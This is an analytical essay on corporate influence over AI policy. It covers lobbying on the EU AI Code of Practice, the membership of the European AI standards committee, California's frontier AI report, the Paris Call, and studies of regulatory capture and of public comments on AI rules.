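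The campaigners also objected to the three consultants that helped run the process. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. Accenture, a partner of several model providers, had bought the second, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and collected questions, but they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. In the Delphi study of AI risks, the writer of such summaries could decide which arguments other experts noticed. These ties and tasks don't show that the consultants slanted a summary. Checking that would require comparing the summaries with the comments.

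The two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the Commission's tender had ruled out bidders with conflicting interests, as Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The outcome is unclear. The Ombudsman had three AI inquiries open in spring 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none of them concerned the consultants.

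### Discrimination and outside testing

The campaigners' most specific evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into systemic ones, which providers had to assess and reduce, and additional ones, which they could consider. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was on the mandatory list. In papers they gave to EU governments, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that the chairs move it to the optional list. The chairs moved it there in the third draft.

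The final text partly reversed this change:

| Version | Treatment of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk that providers must assess |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Risk "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Providers must consider it, and must assess it if they judge it systemic |

Under the final text, providers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. A provider can't ignore risks to fundamental rights, as it could have under the third draft. But the provider is the first to judge whether such a risk is systemic, so the companies kept much of what they had asked for.

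AI companies got less of what they wanted on outside testing. A source at a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though not as hard as it resisted the copyright rules. The final text still requires independent external evaluators to test the most capable models, with two exceptions. A provider can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also skip the test if it searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty.

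Both exceptions have sensible uses, since repeating every test on a minor update would waste evaluators' limited time, but they also allow a company to do less. The company is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough to an old one, and it can offer evaluators terms that few would accept. Regulators could check how often providers use each exception, because the requirement is weaker than it appears if most new models are judged similar to an earlier one.

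### What a changed draft can prove

Google and Microsoft both made the discrimination request before the change, and their wording matched. The matching wording is good evidence that they coordinated or copied from the same source, such as a trade association, so the drafters could not treat the two requests as independent opinions. The timing and wording are weaker evidence that the requests caused the change.

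The chairs could have had a legal reason. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler model can discriminate against job applicants. The chairs also faced political pressure, since the Commission had promised in February 2025 that the Code would not add to companies' burdens, and the US government was attacking EU digital rules. When a company asks for what politicians already want, it will often appear to have influenced a decision that it hardly affected.

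Counting accepted requests also does not settle whether the chairs favour companies, because companies and civil society groups may ask for different kinds of changes. Suppose the chairs accept 80 per cent of requests that fix technical mistakes and 20 per cent of requests that make a rule stricter or looser, whoever makes them. Each side makes 40 requests. Twenty of the companies' requests and ten of civil society's fix mistakes, and the rest make a rule stricter or looser. The chairs would then accept 20 requests from companies and 14 from civil society, even though they treat both sides alike.

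Comparing successive drafts can also miss companies' influence. Drafters who expect companies to reject a rule may never write it down, so no later draft will show its removal. A company can ask for a change it expects drafters to refuse, so that a milder change looks like a fair compromise.

It would help if the chairs kept a public log of who asked for each important change, who opposed it and why the chairs made it. They could also have names removed from written comments before reading them, which would stop them from giving a famous company's comment extra weight. Neither measure would work for arguments made in a closed workshop unless someone published the minutes.

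### The threat not to sign

Companies also have influence over a voluntary code because its sponsors would be embarrassed if nobody signed it. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a civil society representative who thought the Commission did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies could threaten not to sign because officials measured success by signatures. They also report that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the process. Their article is an opinion piece written before the final text appeared, and Oueslati works for an organisation that campaigns on AI governance.

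Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also complained in their lobby papers that the drafts went beyond the Act, but both signed. They may have done so partly because the final text was milder, but their decision also suggests that a company's objections during drafting are a poor guide to what it will accept. Meta's refusal is weak evidence about the final wording, because the company had already announced in February that it would not sign.

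Whether drafters should weaken a code to win signatures depends on what happens to companies that don't sign. Suppose that, of ten companies, four would sign a strict code with ten equally useful measures and nine would sign a mild one with seven.

| If companies that don't sign adopt | Strict code: measures adopted across all ten companies | Mild code: measures adopted across all ten companies |
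|---|---|---|
| No measures | 40 | 63 |
| Six measures each, because the law requires it | 76 | 69 |

The mild code achieves more if companies that don't sign do nothing, but the strict code achieves more if the law makes those companies adopt six measures anyway. Nemitz and Oueslati similarly urge the Commission to use its full bargaining power, because it could give the Code general validity across the EU without the companies' signatures, possibly in a stricter version.

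Officials may find it hard to fix a single clause after drafting ends. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to excuse providers, in some circumstances, from the AI Act's requirement to keep up-to-date information on their models' energy consumption. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity*, a 2026 announcement, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts. If the Commission is right about its powers, a company that wins one bad clause in an otherwise good code is in a strong position, because officials could remove the clause only by rejecting the whole code.

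### Companies on the standards committee

Companies have a more direct role in writing European technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some systems used in hiring. National standards bodies send experts to the committee doing this work, JTC 21, and those experts can include company employees. If the Commission approves a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such standards form part of EU law.

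Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the public could not see who its members worked for. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and asked how many members came from each sector.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission said it had no official figures. A questionnaire from the committee's own group on inclusiveness had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence that industry does not dominate the committee, but the result depends on who answered. Suppose 100 of 200 experts reply, and 55 of them belong to those four groups. If only 30 of the 100 who do not reply belong to them, the four groups make up about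 43 per cent of the committee. "Independents" could also include consultants with company clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients.

An expert with a seat on a committee may still have no time to read its drafts. The Commission helps fund groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The consumer group gets about €1.37 million a year on average for its work on all standards, not just AI, and the trade union group gets €366,000. These groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. Their influence varies. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, while the environmental group seems mainly to observe.

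The Commission defended industry's central role by saying that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes industry expertise. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. That rule would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of much of its knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to publishing members' employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's only comment on publishing employers was that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

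The Commission's staff compare the draft standards with the law, a check that most consensus panels lack. Seven officials follow the committee as observers without a vote. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission also decided that an existing international standard on AI management was unsuitable for one of the Act's requirements, because the two documents use different concepts of risk. Reviewers can catch a standard that falls short of the law, whoever wrote it. They are less likely to catch a problem with a choice that the law leaves open, such as how many errors a hiring system may make.

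Time pressure has weakened another check. CEN and CENELEC normally put a draft standard out for public comment and then hold a formal vote. In October 2025, they announced that, as an exception, they would skip the vote on delayed AI standards if the public comment stage went well, and would deal with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A standard could therefore be published with a serious gap that an outsider had already pointed out.

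After the Commission replied, the European Ombudsman still had questions about the secrecy of the committee's minutes and membership, which it set out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. It found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews their work before approving it (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). It also suggested ways to make the process more transparent. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies have too much influence on the committee.

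### Written comments in California and signatures in Paris

Companies had a smaller role in writing California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to lead a group to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions and published the final version in June. Companies could comment like anyone else. Li also runs an AI start-up, so the group was not completely separate from the industry.

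One change between the versions shows how hard it is to trace influence. The final version warned that evidence of AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown since March. Some submissions may have asked for a stronger warning, but the facts had also changed. In May, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic influenced the report's subject by publishing its own test findings, without needing to negotiate the text.

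The California model suits advice better than binding rules. Companies that have little say over an advisory report can still lobby the legislators who turn it into law. But readers can then compare the experts' advice with the resulting law, which is much harder when companies help write the first text.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, put companies on the same footing as governments. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it alongside six countries, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The text sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate", so if a company decides a test is not appropriate, it is hard to show that it broke the promise. The EU Code, by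 contrast, lists the cases in which a company may skip an outside test, so a regulator can ask which one applies.

When every signatory has to accept every sentence, the least willing one can weaken the text for all of them. A long list of signatures on such a document shows that the signatories were willing to accept it, but is little evidence of what the experts among them think is safe.

### How companies influence AI policy

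Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most.

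| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are perceptions, and the interviews can't show how often each channel works. But several of the channels operate before a panel meets or outside its meetings. Limiting companies to a third of the seats would not change the research field's dependence on their money, or add the questions they dislike to a list that already leaves them out. Wei and his colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent sources of funding. Both would make it easier for people outside the companies to say whether a six-week test is possible.

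Managing information is the easiest of these channels to study, because US agencies have to invite public comments on proposed rules and publish most of the comments they receive. One worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

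Comments from businesses contained fewer citations for their length than those from any other kind of organisation. Comments of the same length from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

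Trade associations often represent the same companies that comment individually. Compared with individual businesses, the associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate and government documents at more than twice the rate. A company can send a short comment full of assertions and leave its association to cite the law, so measuring how much evidence the industry supplies would require counting the two together.

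Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Businesses did not stand out, and 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities. AI researchers routinely publish before peer review, so this does not make the work wrong, but an official would have less outside checking to rely on.

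Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, the paper treats them as "honest brokers", meaning groups that widen officials' choices. The data can't support this, because the team did not record what each comment recommended. A group could cite 30 sources of five kinds and use all of them to argue for a single ban.

Citation counts also don't show how officials used the cited work. The team did not measure this, partly because many of the 40 proposals had not led to regulation. The companies can also try to influence officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, none of which requires them to list their sources.

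Earlier research on US rules outside AI is mixed on how much commenters influence them. Tran and colleagues describe studies by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited and rejected comments, particularly those from well-resourced groups, probably to protect the rule in court. A company that an agency cites often may therefore have lost most of its arguments.
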